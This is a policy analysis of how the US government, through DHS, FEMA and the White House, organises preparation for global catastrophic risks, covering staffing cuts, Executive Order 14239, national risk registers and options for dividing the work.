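Even if DHS has little power to prevent these dangers, it might help by preparing for what they have in common. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, policy researcher Rumtin Sepasspour (2023) argues for an all-hazards approach to global catastrophic risk because nuclear weapons, climate change, pandemics, advanced technologies and space weather share underlying causes, such as geopolitical competition and economic growth, and present governments with similar difficulties. In an August 2024 article featured in the Bulletin's newsletter (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024), he and Courtney Tee made a related argument against managing global threats separately. On this view, many measures address several risks at once, so a government can justify them without knowing which catastrophe will come.

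*Governing Boring Apocalypses* supports part of this argument. It argues that catastrophes may grow out of weaknesses in society and combinations of events that seem minor on their own. A government that looked only for dramatic hazards could miss the weaknesses that several of those hazards would expose.

The argument for planning across hazards is strongest for food. A large nuclear war, a supereruption and a major asteroid impact could all darken the sky and ruin harvests. In the 2024 assessment, the chance of a supereruption within 30 years is about 0.2 percent, while superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2050 at 0.83 percent. If either event would cause a worldwide food shortage, a plan for feeding people through one is about five times as likely to be needed as a plan for eruptions alone. The White House has rejected all-hazards planning as a basis for national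 policy, but this calculation doesn't depend on what officials call the plan.

Backup communications and plans for continuity of government would also help in many kinds of disaster. Radios that work without the internet would be useful after a solar storm, a cyberattack or an AI accident, and a clear order of succession after almost any disaster that killed or isolated senior officials. FEMA already works on both communications and continuity, so it could extend its existing programs.

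The Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial supplies, lets the government put its orders ahead of those from a company's other customers and pay firms to expand production. In *The DPA and Preparing the Nation for Global Catastrophic Risk*, his Senate testimony for the nonprofit Global Shield, Brown argues that government plans for every worst-case scenario rely partly on this law. He also warns that these plans often assume companies can produce whatever officials order. If the only factory making a drug is already running at full capacity, a priority order changes who gets the drug without increasing the supply.

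Brown therefore wants agencies to plan with companies before a crisis and to bring industry experts into government during one. A 2012 executive order put the Secretary of Homeland Security in charge of coordinating plans under the Act, so DHS has some standing to lead this work. But Brown says the interagency committee that Congress created on the Act in 2009 has not produced the regular reports the law requires or given agencies real leadership.

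### Where shared preparation falls short

A measure that reduces several risks is not always the best use of money. Suppose three dangers each cause expected losses of $10 billion a year. A food and communications program that cut all three losses by 10 percent would save $3 billion a year. A safeguard that halved the losses from only one danger would save $5 billion. If the two cost the same, the safeguard is the better choice.

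This matters most for deliberate and technological threats, which usually need their own safeguards. Screening orders for synthetic DNA, for example, does nothing to secure an AI developer's computers. The shared causes that Sepasspour describes suggest some broader forms of prevention, such as easing rivalry between the great powers, which could reduce the risk of nuclear war, biological weapons programs and a careless race to build AI. But that is work for the President and the State Department, and DHS can contribute little to it.

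Plans that work for most hazards may fail against the few that matter most to global catastrophic risk. *Hazards with escalation potential* examined a United Nations list of 302 hazards and identified 10 that could escalate worldwide. It also singled out climate change and AI for their potential to create or worsen other hazards. The escalating hazards tend to affect several systems and get around established responses.

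Planners can also claim to cover all hazards while preparing mainly for familiar ones. Boyd and Wilson (2025) criticize a New Zealand government briefing on long-term hazards for concentrating on local natural disasters and leaving out nuclear war, large eruptions abroad and engineered pandemics. FEMA covers a wider range of hazards, but its public planning scenarios are similarly biased toward disasters it knows how to model.

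The approach helps least against dangers that could leave nobody to respond. The chance that a danger causes extinction is the product of three chances: that it begins, that it then becomes global, and that the global disaster kills everyone. With invented figures of 1 percent, 20 percent and 5 percent, the result is 1 in 10,000. If food reserves and shelters halved the last figure, they would reduce the total as much as halving the chance that the danger begins. But if an asteroid were large enough to kill everyone despite any reserves and shelters, the last figure would stay at 100 percent, and only finding and deflecting the asteroid would help.

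## Staff, money and leadership since January 2025

Preparing for an asteroid or a supereruption takes longer than most officials stay in office. The next assessment under the 2022 Act is not due until after two more presidential elections. An agency coordinating this work would need to keep experienced staff, a steady budget, stable leadership and its partners' trust. DHS has struggled to keep any of these since January 2025, although officials made fewer cuts than they proposed and have reversed some of the cuts they made.

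### Staff

FEMA had 20,300 employees in June 2026, 22 percent fewer than in January 2025 and the smallest number since April 2020, according to *FEMA overhaul now likely as agency gets new leader backed by Congress* (Frank, 2026). Part of this loss reversed recent growth. GAO's *FEMA Workforce* (2026) reports an average of 22,855 employees in fiscal year 2023 and 25,134 in fiscal year 2025. The June 2026 figure is about 11 percent below the fiscal year 2023 average, though the two come from different data.

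FEMA lost 1,502 employees through buyouts, early retirement and similar programs in the year to January 2026. A hiring freeze caused much of the remaining decline in staff, because it kept the agency from replacing most of the people who left for ordinary reasons. Between October 2025 and mid-May 2026, FEMA hired 134 people and lost 2,545, or 19 departures for every hire.

The loss of senior staff probably matters more for coordination than the total number of departures. An executive who has worked with the Energy Department through several blackouts knows whom to call when the next one starts. FEMA usually had 95 to 100 senior executives, and 58 left within a year of President Trump's inauguration, compared with an average of just under 13 a year over the previous three years. Officials at headquarters and in seven of FEMA's ten regions told GAO that they had lost leadership and institutional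 knowledge, and some regions now have many leaders in acting roles.

FEMA has begun to reverse some of its staff losses. Its largest group of employees works on temporary contracts to support disaster response and recovery. In early 2026 the agency let 152 of 778 expiring contracts lapse, and GAO found no evidence that leaders had assessed how this would affect disaster response. Unions, nonprofits and local governments were already suing over the policy. By May FEMA was offering the former employees new appointments, and that month DHS partly lifted the hiring freeze.

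FEMA has few reserve staff for a very large disaster. When it runs out of its own staff, it can call on a surge force of employees who volunteer from other agencies. FEMA expected about 240 volunteers for the 2026 hurricane season, down from 600 in 2025, because the other agencies had also lost staff. A FEMA spokesperson nevertheless said the agency was ready for the season, according to Inside Climate News' *FEMA Downsizing Exacerbates Longstanding Problems, Imperils Disaster Response, Federal Watchdog Says*. That claim is hard to judge because officials at headquarters and in all ten regions told GAO that FEMA had not continued its workforce planning for the season.

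Staff who stay at an agency can also be diverted from their usual work. *House Dems say Trump border operations weakened FEMA* (Frank, 2026) reports that in July 2026, Democrats on the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee called FEMA "hollowed out" and accused the administration of illegally diverting its employees. The Post-Katrina Act bars DHS from diverting FEMA's assets or functions for the "principal and continuing use" of another part of the department. A short loan of staff might be legal, so whether the diversions broke the law depends partly on how long they lasted. Either way, a Secretary who needed people elsewhere could easily take them from a small team working on catastrophic risk.

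CISA lost about a third of its workforce, a larger share than FEMA lost. It later began a hiring drive, but in August 2026 it stopped offering some of its assessments. Recruits will not quickly replace the people who left. The NRMC needs analysts who understand how a power grid or a payment system fails and can keep its work on the National Critical Functions current.

### Cuts that officials proposed and cuts they made

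The deepest cuts officials discussed for FEMA have not taken place. In NPR's *Inside the failed mission to eliminate FEMA* (2026), David Richardson, who ran the agency for much of 2025, said he arrived that May intending to cut the headquarters staff from about 6,000 to no more than 2,000 by November. DHS leaders did not approve the plan, and in July a DHS official told him that a presidential council would decide FEMA's future instead.

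FEMA also sent DHS a staffing plan, according to NOTUS's *FEMA Cut Staff Without Planning for Future Work, Watchdog Says*. Legis1's *FEMA Cut Its Workforce*, which relies on NOTUS, reports that the plan would have halved the workforce.

| Measure | Status by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Halving FEMA's staff | Proposed; the actual fall was 22 percent by June |
| Cutting headquarters to 2,000 people | Proposed; DHS leaders did not approve it |
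| Letting temporary contracts lapse | Carried out for 152 people; FEMA later offered new appointments |
| Ending a major preparedness grant program | Attempted; failed after a court challenge |
| Breaking up the weapons of mass destruction office | Enacted in the 2026 appropriations act |
| Moving some of that office's work into CISA | Proposed in the 2027 budget request |
| Winding down routine disaster aid | Proposed in a leaked FEMA memo |
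| Making FEMA independent of DHS | Proposed in a bill that a House committee approved |

Courts and existing law explain some of the gap between what officials proposed and what they did. The Post-Katrina Act bars the Secretary from substantially reducing FEMA's capabilities, and the plaintiffs in the contract case relied on that provision. No similar clause protects the NRMC's list of functions or a risk team in the policy office.

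Political support also protected FEMA. Former administrator Deanne Criswell told NPR that many Republican communities depended on its aid. Officials from Texas and Florida sat on the president's council and publicly argued for reforming FEMA rather than abolishing it. Catastrophic-risk work has no such defenders, because few communities would notice if DHS stopped comparing the risks of engineered pandemics and solar storms.

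### Money

The White House also tried to shrink CISA through the budget. For 2026, it asked Congress to cut the agency by $491 million, arguing that CISA had strayed from protecting networks and infrastructure into policing speech. It proposed reducing the NRMC, among other units. The law behind the center's modeling program does more to protect the program's existence than its funding. The people who build the models can find work elsewhere, and some may leave because of a proposed cut before Congress votes on it.

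DHS then went without regular funding from February 14, 2026, and the House did not approve the appropriations act until April 30, almost 11 weeks later. During a lapse, federal law generally lets agencies continue work that protects life and property, so rescue crews and border officers stay on duty. Long-range studies and exercises are much easier to suspend. Catastrophic-risk coordination that depended on DHS's yearly appropriations would therefore lose time whenever Congress and the President failed to agree on the department's budget, even if the dispute was about something else.

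In June 2025, DHS began requiring the Secretary's personal approval for every contract, grant and award above $100,000. Some FEMA officials told GAO that this had delayed their grants, and the loss of grant staff in six regions made the delays worse. Secretary Markwayne Mullin withdrew the rule in April 2026. The episode shows that a Secretary can change a lot without a new law, and that a successor can quickly reverse those changes.

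### Leaders and direction

Kristi Noem, who imposed the approval rule, had promised to eliminate FEMA. She lost her job as Secretary in March 2026, and Mullin, a former senator from Oklahoma, replaced her. According to Andrew Rumbach, a disaster-policy researcher quoted by NPR, Mullin had worked extensively with FEMA after disasters in his state.

FEMA had four acting heads between January 2025 and July 2026, the highest turnover in at least 15 years. The law requires an administrator who knows emergency management and has at least five years of executive experience. Richardson, one of the four, had no background in disaster management and told NPR that "FEMA's not my thing". Craig Fugate, who ran FEMA under President Obama, told Frank that an acting head is not in a position to introduce new programs. He credited the last acting head, Bob Fenton, with restarting hiring and training.

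Cameron Hamilton was the first of the four, and the Senate confirmed him as administrator in August 2026. In the spring of 2025 he wrote a memo titled "Abolishing FEMA", according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s FEMA Pick Aimed to ‘Radically’ Shrink Disaster Agency* (2026). He then told a House hearing that eliminating FEMA would not be in the public's interest, and lost his post the next day, according to Associated Press' *Trump's pick to lead the nation's embattled disaster relief agency faces questions* (2026). Employees and state officials have reason to prefer a leader who lost his job for defending the agency. FEMA also now has a confirmed administrator to carry out its share of the 2022 Act's duties, for the first time in 19 months.

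CISA still has no Senate-confirmed director. Its acting director, Nick Andersen, has nevertheless made large changes, including the shift toward about 100 priority companies. Persuading outsiders that these changes will last is harder than making them, because a confirmed director could choose different priorities.

FEMA has also lacked a strategic plan since May 2025, when it withdrew its 2022–2026 plan, saying the goals had no connection to the White House's priorities or FEMA's mission. It expected to write a replacement that summer but had not published one by July 2026. Officials said they were waiting for the president's council, which missed its deadline three times. Frank reports that DHS told GAO that the new plan would follow the confirmation of an administrator and that a staffing review would follow the plan.

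FEMA reduced its staff and planned to decide afterwards what the remaining staff were for, which is the reverse of what a coordinator should do. GAO recommended that Congress consider requiring workforce planning before any major staffing decision. DHS agreed with GAO's separate recommendations to FEMA, including one for a new strategic plan.

### Advisers and confidential talks with industry

In January 2025 the administration dismissed the members of all the department's advisory committees, including FEMA's National Advisory Council, which Congress had created to bring in outside experts. The presidential council on FEMA's future still consulted the public, receiving more than 11,700 comments and holding 17 listening sessions, according to the Congressional Research Service. But that council disbanded after completing its one task, while a standing committee can return to a problem year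 after year.

The end of the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council in 2025 was a greater loss for work on catastrophic risk. The council gave government and industry a legal way to talk in private. Federal law normally requires groups that advise the government to meet in public and keep open records, and a water company would be reluctant to explain in public how an attacker could stop its pumps.

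CISA can still talk to companies one at a time, as it is doing with its priority companies, but cascading failures are harder to find that way than in a group discussion. A chemical supplier may not know that three water utilities have no other source, and each utility may assume it can buy from the same backup supplier. DHS proposed a replacement framework in July 2026, as Geller reported, but companies would need time to trust new rules even after they took effect.

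### Leaving routine disasters to the states

The administration's main argument for changing FEMA is that small disasters distract it from large ones. In June, Hamilton (2026) told senators in *Hamilton HSGAC Written Testimony* that the agency was established "to provide focused support during catastrophic disasters" and had strayed into managing every kind of emergency. He argued that states too often use it as a financial backstop for routine problems.

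The argument has some support outside the administration. According to the Congressional Research Service, GAO and FEMA have both concluded that the cost thresholds for public rebuilding aid are too low. When thresholds lag inflation, damage that a state could once have paid for alone begins to qualify for federal money. Fugate said in News From The States' *FEMA is off the chopping block* (2026) that both parties have long discussed having states pay more of the cost.

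President Trump created the FEMA Review Council in January 2025 to examine the agency, chaired by the Secretaries of Homeland Security and Defense. The council's final report, approved on May 7, 2026, recommends higher thresholds and replacing the slow reimbursement of individual rebuilding projects with a lump sum based on the hazard and the population affected. News reports had described a dispute over an earlier proposal to halve FEMA's staff. The final report recommends moving employees out of Washington, reducing their number, and reviewing how many people FEMA needs. Phil Bryant, a council member and former governor of Mississippi, described its approach as "Locally executed, state managed and federally supported", according to FEDagent's *FEMA Shake-Up*.

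In late September, Hamilton issued a memorandum that treats emergency management as the coordination of emergency services to save lives and property and keep essential operations going, according to Gardner's *A Redefinition of “Emergency Management” Could Upend FEMA’s Mission* (2026). Political Wire's *FEMA Tells States to Handle Disasters On Their Own* (2026), quoting Politico, reports that on October 20 he told state officials to build up enough money and capability to handle most disasters without federal help.

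A leaked FEMA memo went further and called for winding down routine disaster assistance within six months, according to *Last Chance*, an opinion article published in November (Richardson, 2026). The Review Council had considered it "imperative" to phase in its own changes over two to three years. Hamilton told a House subcommittee on November 19 that immediate and lasting reform was needed but gave few details, according to *FEMA chief, US House members push for emergency management changes* (News From The States, 2026).

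Critics doubt that the states can take over so soon. Tennessee's governor asked for $100 million for a state disaster fund, and the legislature approved $44.2 million. Lynn Budd, who directs Wyoming's homeland security office and leads the national association of state emergency managers, told News From The States that the change "cannot happen overnight". Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, argued that worsening disasters require a stronger federal system.

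The President's decisions on aid have also become harder to predict. A Politico analysis in March found that he had approved 89 percent of requests from Republican-led states and 23 percent of those from Democratic-led states. Fugate attributes part of the gap to snow, because many of the rejected requests were for snow, which the administration wants states to pay for, and many snowy states elect Democrats. He has not seen the administration refuse help after a catastrophic disaster. Still, a governor who doubts that federal help will come has less reason to share information with FEMA or plan around it.

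Richardson expects the leaked plan to fail. He argues that headquarters has too many staff, that states have grown used to federal money, and that members of Congress would face a backlash for taking it away. He insults his former colleagues throughout his article, and he has an interest in showing that his own plan was better. But his political prediction is plausible, and it gets some support from the administration's 2027 budget request, which came before the leak and still includes billions of dollars for the Disaster Relief Fund.

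### A FEMA outside DHS

Congress is considering a different remedy, the Fixing Emergency Management for Americans Act, which would take FEMA out of DHS and make it a cabinet-level agency (Congressional Research Service, *The FEMA Act of 2025*, 2026). FEMA's head last had cabinet rank under President Clinton, before the agency joined DHS.

The bill's supporters argue that tension between the Secretary and the Administrator can weaken disaster response, and that an independent FEMA would have clearer lines of authority. The Natural Hazards Center's *Escaping the Security Trap* adds that moving FEMA out of DHS would help restore public trust. Opponents reply that reorganizing would take staff time and money without fixing slow, complicated aid programs. Fugate opposed separation in 2002 and still wanted FEMA inside DHS in 2009. In House testimony, Fugate (2026) said he now finds the case for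 independence stronger, though he then turned to more practical matters.

The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee approved the bill 57 to 3 in September 2025. It had still not reached the House floor by mid-July 2026 (Davidson 2026, *Graves, Larsen renew push for FEMA overhaul bill*), and as of May it had no companion bill in the Senate. If the bill has not become law when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to start again.

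The 2022 Act gives the catastrophic-risk assessment jointly to the Secretary and the FEMA Administrator. The bill to make FEMA independent would transfer FEMA's existing functions to the new agency, which would probably move the Administrator's share of the assessment out of DHS and leave the Secretary's share behind. If the two disagreed, for example about how much attention to give AI, neither could overrule the other, and the White House would have to settle it.

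The relief provisions would become even more awkward. The Secretary would have to add a relief strategy to the federal operational plans, but the people with the most experience delivering relief would work for the Administrator. The Administrator would also lead the exercise that tests the strategy. The Secretary would then have to report to Congress on another agency's exercise and recommend ways to fill the gaps it revealed.

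DHS would keep CISA's analysts and the policy office, so it could still study how catastrophes might affect the country. But it would lose FEMA's mission assignments, its strongest coordination tool. It could also lose the programs that Congress had just moved to FEMA from the weapons of mass destruction office.

FEMA itself might become a better candidate. An Administrator with cabinet rank could deal with the Secretaries of Energy and Defense more nearly as an equal. The bill would also give FEMA some work that now belongs to the Secretary of Homeland Security, including directing the Nuclear Incident Response Team during disasters. However, it would remove the explicit reference to terrorism from FEMA's mission, which could weaken the agency's case for planning for an engineered pandemic or an attack using AI. Cabinet rank also would not give FEMA expertise in estimating how likely such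 dangers are.

Congress could avoid splitting the duty by assigning the whole assessment to one official. The bill already requires the Administrator to recommend any further legislation that the separation makes necessary, and those recommendations could include an amendment to the 2022 Act. The House committee behind the bill is also one of the four committees that receive the catastrophic-risk report, so it is well placed to notice the problem.

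### Whether a smaller FEMA would turn to catastrophes

Some of the evidence supports Hamilton's claim that FEMA takes on too much. In June 2026 FEMA still had 1,079 open disasters, some of them years old. The share of its field staff available to deploy was 4 percent in November 2024 and 15 percent when floods struck Texas in July 2025. An agency this busy has little time to rehearse its response to a nuclear war or a continental blackout.

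FEMA could have more staff available for a catastrophe if it responded to fewer small disasters without cutting jobs. Suppose the agency has 10,000 field staff, with 8,500 working on disasters and 1,500 available. If a third of those 8,500 are on small disasters that states could handle, leaving those disasters to the states would raise the number available to about 4,300. But if FEMA also cut 2,800 jobs because it had less to do, the number would fall back to about 1,500. The Review Council wants FEMA to have both a smaller role and a smaller staff, so it is unclear how much capacity the agency would gain.

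Routine work may also have caused less of the strain than the administration suggests. The low point in November 2024 followed hurricanes Helene and Milton, which hit the Southeast within two weeks of each other. FEMA deployed 13,500 employees, the most in its history, and some had not completed their training. Disasters of that size would remain a federal responsibility under the new approach. Smaller disasters also give employees experience, which an agency that deployed only once every few years would have to replace with many more exercises.

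Hamilton appears to use "catastrophic" to mean very large versions of the disasters FEMA already handles, which the 2022 Act would call catastrophic incidents. His written testimony does not mention global catastrophic risk or the Act. He has relevant experience from the Navy SEALs, where he helped plan responses to chemical, biological and radiological terrorism, and his new definition of emergency management includes continuity of operations. But the definition does not mention reducing the chance of a disaster, which would be most of a global-risk coordinator's job.

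Shifting capability to the states would help in some catastrophes but hurt in others. In a pandemic that hits the whole country at once, a state with its own supplies and trained staff would be better off than one waiting for federal deliveries, as the shortages of 2020 showed. But the relief strategy that Congress ordered has to assume that state governments can barely function. Supplies and skills that only the states held might then be out of reach, and a smaller FEMA would have less to send.

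An agency that helped only after rare catastrophes would also face a political risk, because fewer people would defend its budget in the years between them. FEMA has supporters in every state because it provides routine aid, and they seem to have helped save it in 2025.

DHS remains a possible home for catastrophic-risk coordination despite the upheaval. The legal duty is still in force, FEMA and CISA are hiring again, and a confirmed Administrator can plan further ahead than an acting one. But the upheaval is a strong reason not to give DHS a larger role without stronger legal protection, because in two years the department lost much of its experience and cut several of its links to outside experts. Hamilton could strengthen the case for DHS by using FEMA's next strategic plan to reserve staff for catastrophic planning and set a date for the exercise that the 2022 Act requires.

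## White House leadership and the part left to DHS

Hamilton can decide how FEMA prepares for a catastrophe, but the White House now ranks the country's risks and decides what the country should prepare for. President Trump gave that job to his national security adviser on March 18, 2025, in *Executive Order 14239* (2025). The order's stated purpose is to have states, towns and individuals take on more of the preparation for disasters.

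### What the order moved

The order sets six tasks, and the national security adviser leads five of them.

| Task | Leader | Main partners | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Resilience Strategy | National security adviser | The President's economic policy adviser | June 16, 2025 |
| Review of infrastructure policy | National security adviser | Director of the White House science office | September 14, 2025 |
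| Review of plans for continuity of government | National security adviser | Relevant agencies | September 14, 2025 |
| Review of preparedness and response policy | National security adviser | Relevant agencies | November 13, 2025 |
| National Risk Register | National security adviser | Budget director | November 13, 2025 |
| Changes to the lists of national "functions" | Secretary of Homeland Security | National Security Council | March 18, 2026 |

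The reviews cover most of the presidential directives behind DHS's coordinating work, including National Security Memorandum 22 on infrastructure, the 2011 directive that led to the National Preparedness Goal, and a 2003 directive that made the Secretary the principal federal official for managing domestic incidents. The adviser can recommend that the President rewrite or cancel any of them.

The Secretary of Homeland Security led the comparison of national risks that President Obama ordered in 2011. President Trump gave much the same job to the national security adviser, working with the director of the Office of Management and Budget, which prepares the President's budget request. Their National Risk Register must quantify the risks, and its estimates must inform federal budget priorities, the work of the intelligence agencies, and investment by states and companies.

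DHS's own assessments never had such a direct route to the budget. The 2022 law does not list the budget director among the officials DHS must involve, and the interagency committee that the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs proposed did not include the director either. The order is better designed on this point. A ranking that guides spending will also attract lobbying. The law firm Wiley's *Trump EO on Preparedness and Resilience Could Signal Major Shifts in Federal Role* warned companies in sectors such as water and energy that the new policies could affect them.

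DHS leads only one task, in which the Secretary must propose changes to six overlapping lists of functions, including CISA's National Critical Functions, to help states, localities and individuals understand the federal role. GAO's 2022 interviews suggest that the lists need explaining. But the easiest way to simplify the National Critical Functions would be to drop the thousands of subfunctions and dependencies beneath them, which are the most useful part for tracing how a catastrophe spreads.

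On March 13, 2025, five days before the order, DHS issued directives to devolve most of the management of infrastructure risk to the states, according to the Congressional Research Service. Although a state can inspect its own water plants, it cannot easily trace failures that start in other states.

The order leaves in place any authority that Congress has given a department, so the Secretary and the FEMA Administrator must still give Congress the catastrophic-risk assessment. The law and the order therefore each require a group of officials to assess the worst risks, but neither requires the two groups to use each other's work.

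### Whether the register exists

As of December 2026, no published National Risk Register is readily available. The Congressional Research Service reported in March 2026, four months after the register's deadline, that the policy documents the order called for were not available. The strategy appeared a year late, on June 24, 2026, according to IANS's *Trump unveils strategy to shield US from threats* (2026), and it refers to the register as still to come. The White House may have a draft or a secret version. That could help the budget director, but states and companies cannot base investments on numbers they have not seen.

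The adviser is responsible for developing the register and must ensure officials review it at least every four years. The order does not create an office or assign permanent staff to keep it current.

The register covers "natural and malign risks to our national infrastructure, related systems, and their users", a narrower scope than the 2022 law's. Asteroids, supereruptions and new diseases are natural risks, and a nuclear attack is a malign one. Since nearly every American uses infrastructure, the word "users" could extend the scope to mass deaths from a pandemic.

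Read literally, the register's definition leaves out accidents, which are neither natural nor malign, such as a virus escaping from a laboratory or an AI system causing unintended damage. The 2022 law expressly includes accidental threats from emerging technologies. The register's definition also leaves out most harm to people overseas.

The order does not mention global catastrophic or existential risk. Its opening refers to "global and dynamic threats and hazards", which gives an adviser some support for including such risks but does not require it.

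### Two readings of the strategy

The White House's *National Resilience Strategy* (2026) sets out principles for the register and for federal policy generally. Its goal is that no adversary or hazard can hold the country or its core interests at risk. It does not assign work to DHS, FEMA or any other department by name. It says the all-hazards approach to planning "has reached the limit of its utility" and calls for "realistic assessments rather than extreme, speculative, or fantastical scenarios".

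This could be read as a rejection of work on global catastrophic risk. Under the U.S. Code, DHS must list potential threats "including even those that may have very low likelihood", but an official could remove many of those from the register as fantastical. This could happen without hostility to the subject, as it did when FEMA chose its national scenarios in 2019. The strategy mentions space weather but not pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids or climate change, and it treats AI as a technology to build and use. It also calls for "revising risk assessment requirements", although only Congress can change those in the 2022 Act.

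The strategy's emphasis on measurable returns adds to the difficulty. Suppose a catastrophe would cost the country $10 trillion, and a program costing $100 million a year would cut its likelihood by 10 percent. If the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, the program prevents expected losses of $1 billion a year (0.001 × 0.1 × $10 trillion). If the chance is 1 in 100,000, the program prevents only $10 million a year and is a poor investment. Experts could easily disagree by a factor of 100 about the risk from a new technology. Officials also would not see the benefit in the accounts, because in almost every year the catastrophe would not happen even without the program.

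The strategy can also be read more favorably. It criticizes all-hazards planning for dealing with "isolated emergencies rather than systemic disruption", and a global catastrophe would be an extreme case of systemic disruption. It also warns against preparing for a repeat of the latest disaster, as researchers who study global risks often do. And it would concentrate federal effort on "events no state can manage alone". Tennessee can rebuild a road after a flood, but it cannot deflect an asteroid, deter a nuclear attack or develop a vaccine for an engineered virus. Under the administration's own principle, these dangers should be among the highest federal priorities.

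On this reading, "realistic" refers to the quality of the evidence, so a rare event could still be realistic. Supereruptions are rare, for example, but geologists can study the deposits that earlier ones left.

The favorable reading works well for supervolcanoes, asteroids, natural pandemics and nuclear weapons, but less well for engineered pandemics and AI, because requiring good numbers tends to exclude dangers that scientists have only begun to study. The administration does not dismiss AI risks altogether. In June 2026, the month the strategy came out, the President signed an order on AI that led to Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse where AI developers, infrastructure companies and agencies work together to find and fix software flaws, according to CDO Magazine. But software flaws are a familiar problem that AI has made more urgent. How the White House treats the risk of an AI system escaping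 human control would better show what it considers speculative.

The strategy does not define "realistic", so whoever writes the register must choose between the readings. The adviser could settle much of this by telling analysts to judge a scenario by the evidence that it could happen, and to report a wide range when they cannot give a good estimate.

### The British register

The United Kingdom's Cabinet Office, which coordinates the work of the other departments, already publishes the kind of register that President Trump ordered. The latest edition, *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out on July 14. It is the public version of an internal government assessment and covers the likelihood and potential impact of a wide range of risks.

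Officials revise the ratings as they learn more. In this edition, they raised water supply failure to the highest impact level after finding that it would harm essential services much more than they had thought, according to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). They also added a risk of widespread digital failure, drawing on the global IT outage of July 2024. Water failure and a pandemic are now the two most severe risks on the list, according to *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026), an article from BCI, a business continuity organization.

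The British system also has an internal plan for each catastrophic risk that divides the work between the Cabinet Office and a lead department, according to a UK government update on its response to the country's COVID-19 inquiry. But the assessment behind these plans covers "acute" risks, so slow-building dangers need a separate process.

In November 2026, a House of Lords committee still found the country seriously underprepared. According to UK Parliament's *Government must act urgently to prepare UK for growing risks* (2026), the committee blamed fragmented leadership for the failure to turn national plans into consistent action. It also found that plans too often deal with single emergencies and neglect cascading crises. The committee wants a Cabinet minister whose only job is resilience, supported by a Chief Resilience Officer at the highest rank of the civil service. The government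 has introduced five officers with that title, according to the UK government (2026), but they belong to a local emergency planning program.

A respected assessment can also be badly wrong. Before COVID-19, British officials ranked a pandemic among their most serious risks but expected it to be influenza. A speaker in a House of Lords (2023) debate recalled that they had thought a coronavirus might cause up to 100 deaths. By the time of the debate, COVID-19 had killed some 211,000 people in the country. Yet a senior official had told Parliament that other governments regarded the British assessment as a gold standard. This is a good reason for the American register to include severe scenarios that look unlikely. Raine warned in *Half of the National Risk Register is Missing* that a good register is not the same as a good system.

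The British case suggests that putting the register at the center of government makes risks easier to compare but does not ensure that departments act on the results. The committee's remedy was a senior leader with no other duties. The American design would also lack such a leader, because the national security adviser has to deal with wars and diplomatic crises as well.

### Four ways to divide the work

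The United States could organize catastrophic-risk work in several ways. DHS could lead alone, or the White House could lead with a permanent DHS staff as its secretariat. DHS could also keep only the assessment and the exercises, or an independent FEMA could take over the whole task. The table compares these arrangements on the six tests for a coordination home.

| Test | DHS leads alone | White House leads, DHS is secretariat | DHS only assesses and runs exercises | Independent FEMA leads |
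|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range of threats | Wide on paper; weak on war and dangers abroad | Widest, because all departments report to the President | Wide in the assessment; exercises cover relief | Good on disasters at home; weak on AI and war |
| Time horizon | 30 years in law; one year in the budget | Short for the leaders; longer for a permanent staff | 30 years, but with a new report only every ten | Mostly the days and months after a disaster |
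| Analytic skill | CISA's analysts and outside contractors | The same, plus specialists and intelligence from other departments | Mostly contractors | Good on consequences; weak on likelihood |
| Authority | Little outside DHS | Strong while the President is interested | Almost none | Strong after a disaster declaration; weak before |
| Staff and money | No dedicated funding | Few people at the White House; DHS staff need their own funding | Cheapest | Large staff, but busy with disasters |
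| Durability | Duty in law, but no permanent team | Weak under an order; better under a law | Duty in law, but easy to neglect | Depends on a bill that has not passed |

### DHS in the lead

The Secretary already has a duty to assess catastrophic risks and could set up a small team in the policy office without anyone's approval. The Secretary could lead other departments only if Congress changed the clause in the 2022 Act that limits the new authority to assessments and reports. A modest amendment could require each department to give DHS its data and to reply in writing to any recommendation within a few months. The President could also order this, though the next President could withdraw the order.

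The most likely failure is that other departments would ignore the results, as Health and Human Services did with DHS's bioterrorism assessments. Suppose the Secretary of Homeland Security ranked engineered pandemics first and the White House register ranked cyberattacks first. The budget director would follow the register, having helped write it, and health officials would have little reason to change their plans to match the Secretary's ranking. DHS leadership would work only if the President stopped producing a competing ranking or told the budget director to use DHS's.

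The Secretary's other duties are also a problem, because a crisis at the border would usually draw the Secretary's attention away from global catastrophic risk.

### A White House lead with a DHS secretariat

In this arrangement, the national security adviser would chair a committee of departments, and the budget director would turn the committee's ranking into instructions for the next budget. A permanent staff in the DHS policy office would collect each department's estimates, challenge weak ones, and record who had agreed to do what. FEMA would run the exercises, and the DHS staff would tell the committee when a department had not fixed a problem found in an exercise.

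The Senate committee's 2022 bill, which placed an interagency committee under the President, comes close to this model. It linked assessment to funding in one area by directing the President to propose a budget for keeping the government running through a global catastrophe. However, it did not give the interagency committee a permanent staff.

President Trump could set up most of this arrangement without a new law. He would need to amend Executive Order 14239 so that the register covers global and accidental risks, and name a DHS office to support it. Congress would still have to pay for the staff. Gold Eagle shows that the administration is willing to work this way. The White House leads it in partnership with the Treasury, the Defense Department and, through CISA, DHS.

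The arrangement could fail quickly if the White House lost interest. The Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* reports that as many as 30 White House staff worked on biological security at the end of the Biden administration. After the Trump administration's cuts, at times no official worked on it exclusively, according to a Washington Post report that the article cites. The administration also moved pandemic preparedness from a separate White House office into the National Security Council. The Atlantic Council considers that move reasonable, because the separate office had divided the work. But Congress had created that office by law in 2022, so even a law may not protect a White House unit from a President who wants to reorganize it.

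Influence inside the White House also depends more on individuals than on their titles. Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* describes power there as "somewhat informal" and quick to shift, and identifies Chief of Staff Susie Wiles as a central figure in the government's response to AI security threats. If a DHS secretariat reported to the national security adviser, someone else might be making the decisions.

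The DHS staff would be the main protection against these failures. They could keep the estimates and records through a change of President, so a new adviser could start from their work. But they would have little power of their own, and if the committee stopped meeting, nobody would read their records. Interagency committees can lose their force, as Brown found with the Defense Production Act committee.

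### Assessment and exercises only

DHS could also do only what the 2022 Act requires: the assessment, the relief annex and the exercise to test the annex. This option is closest to the current arrangement and needs no new law or order.

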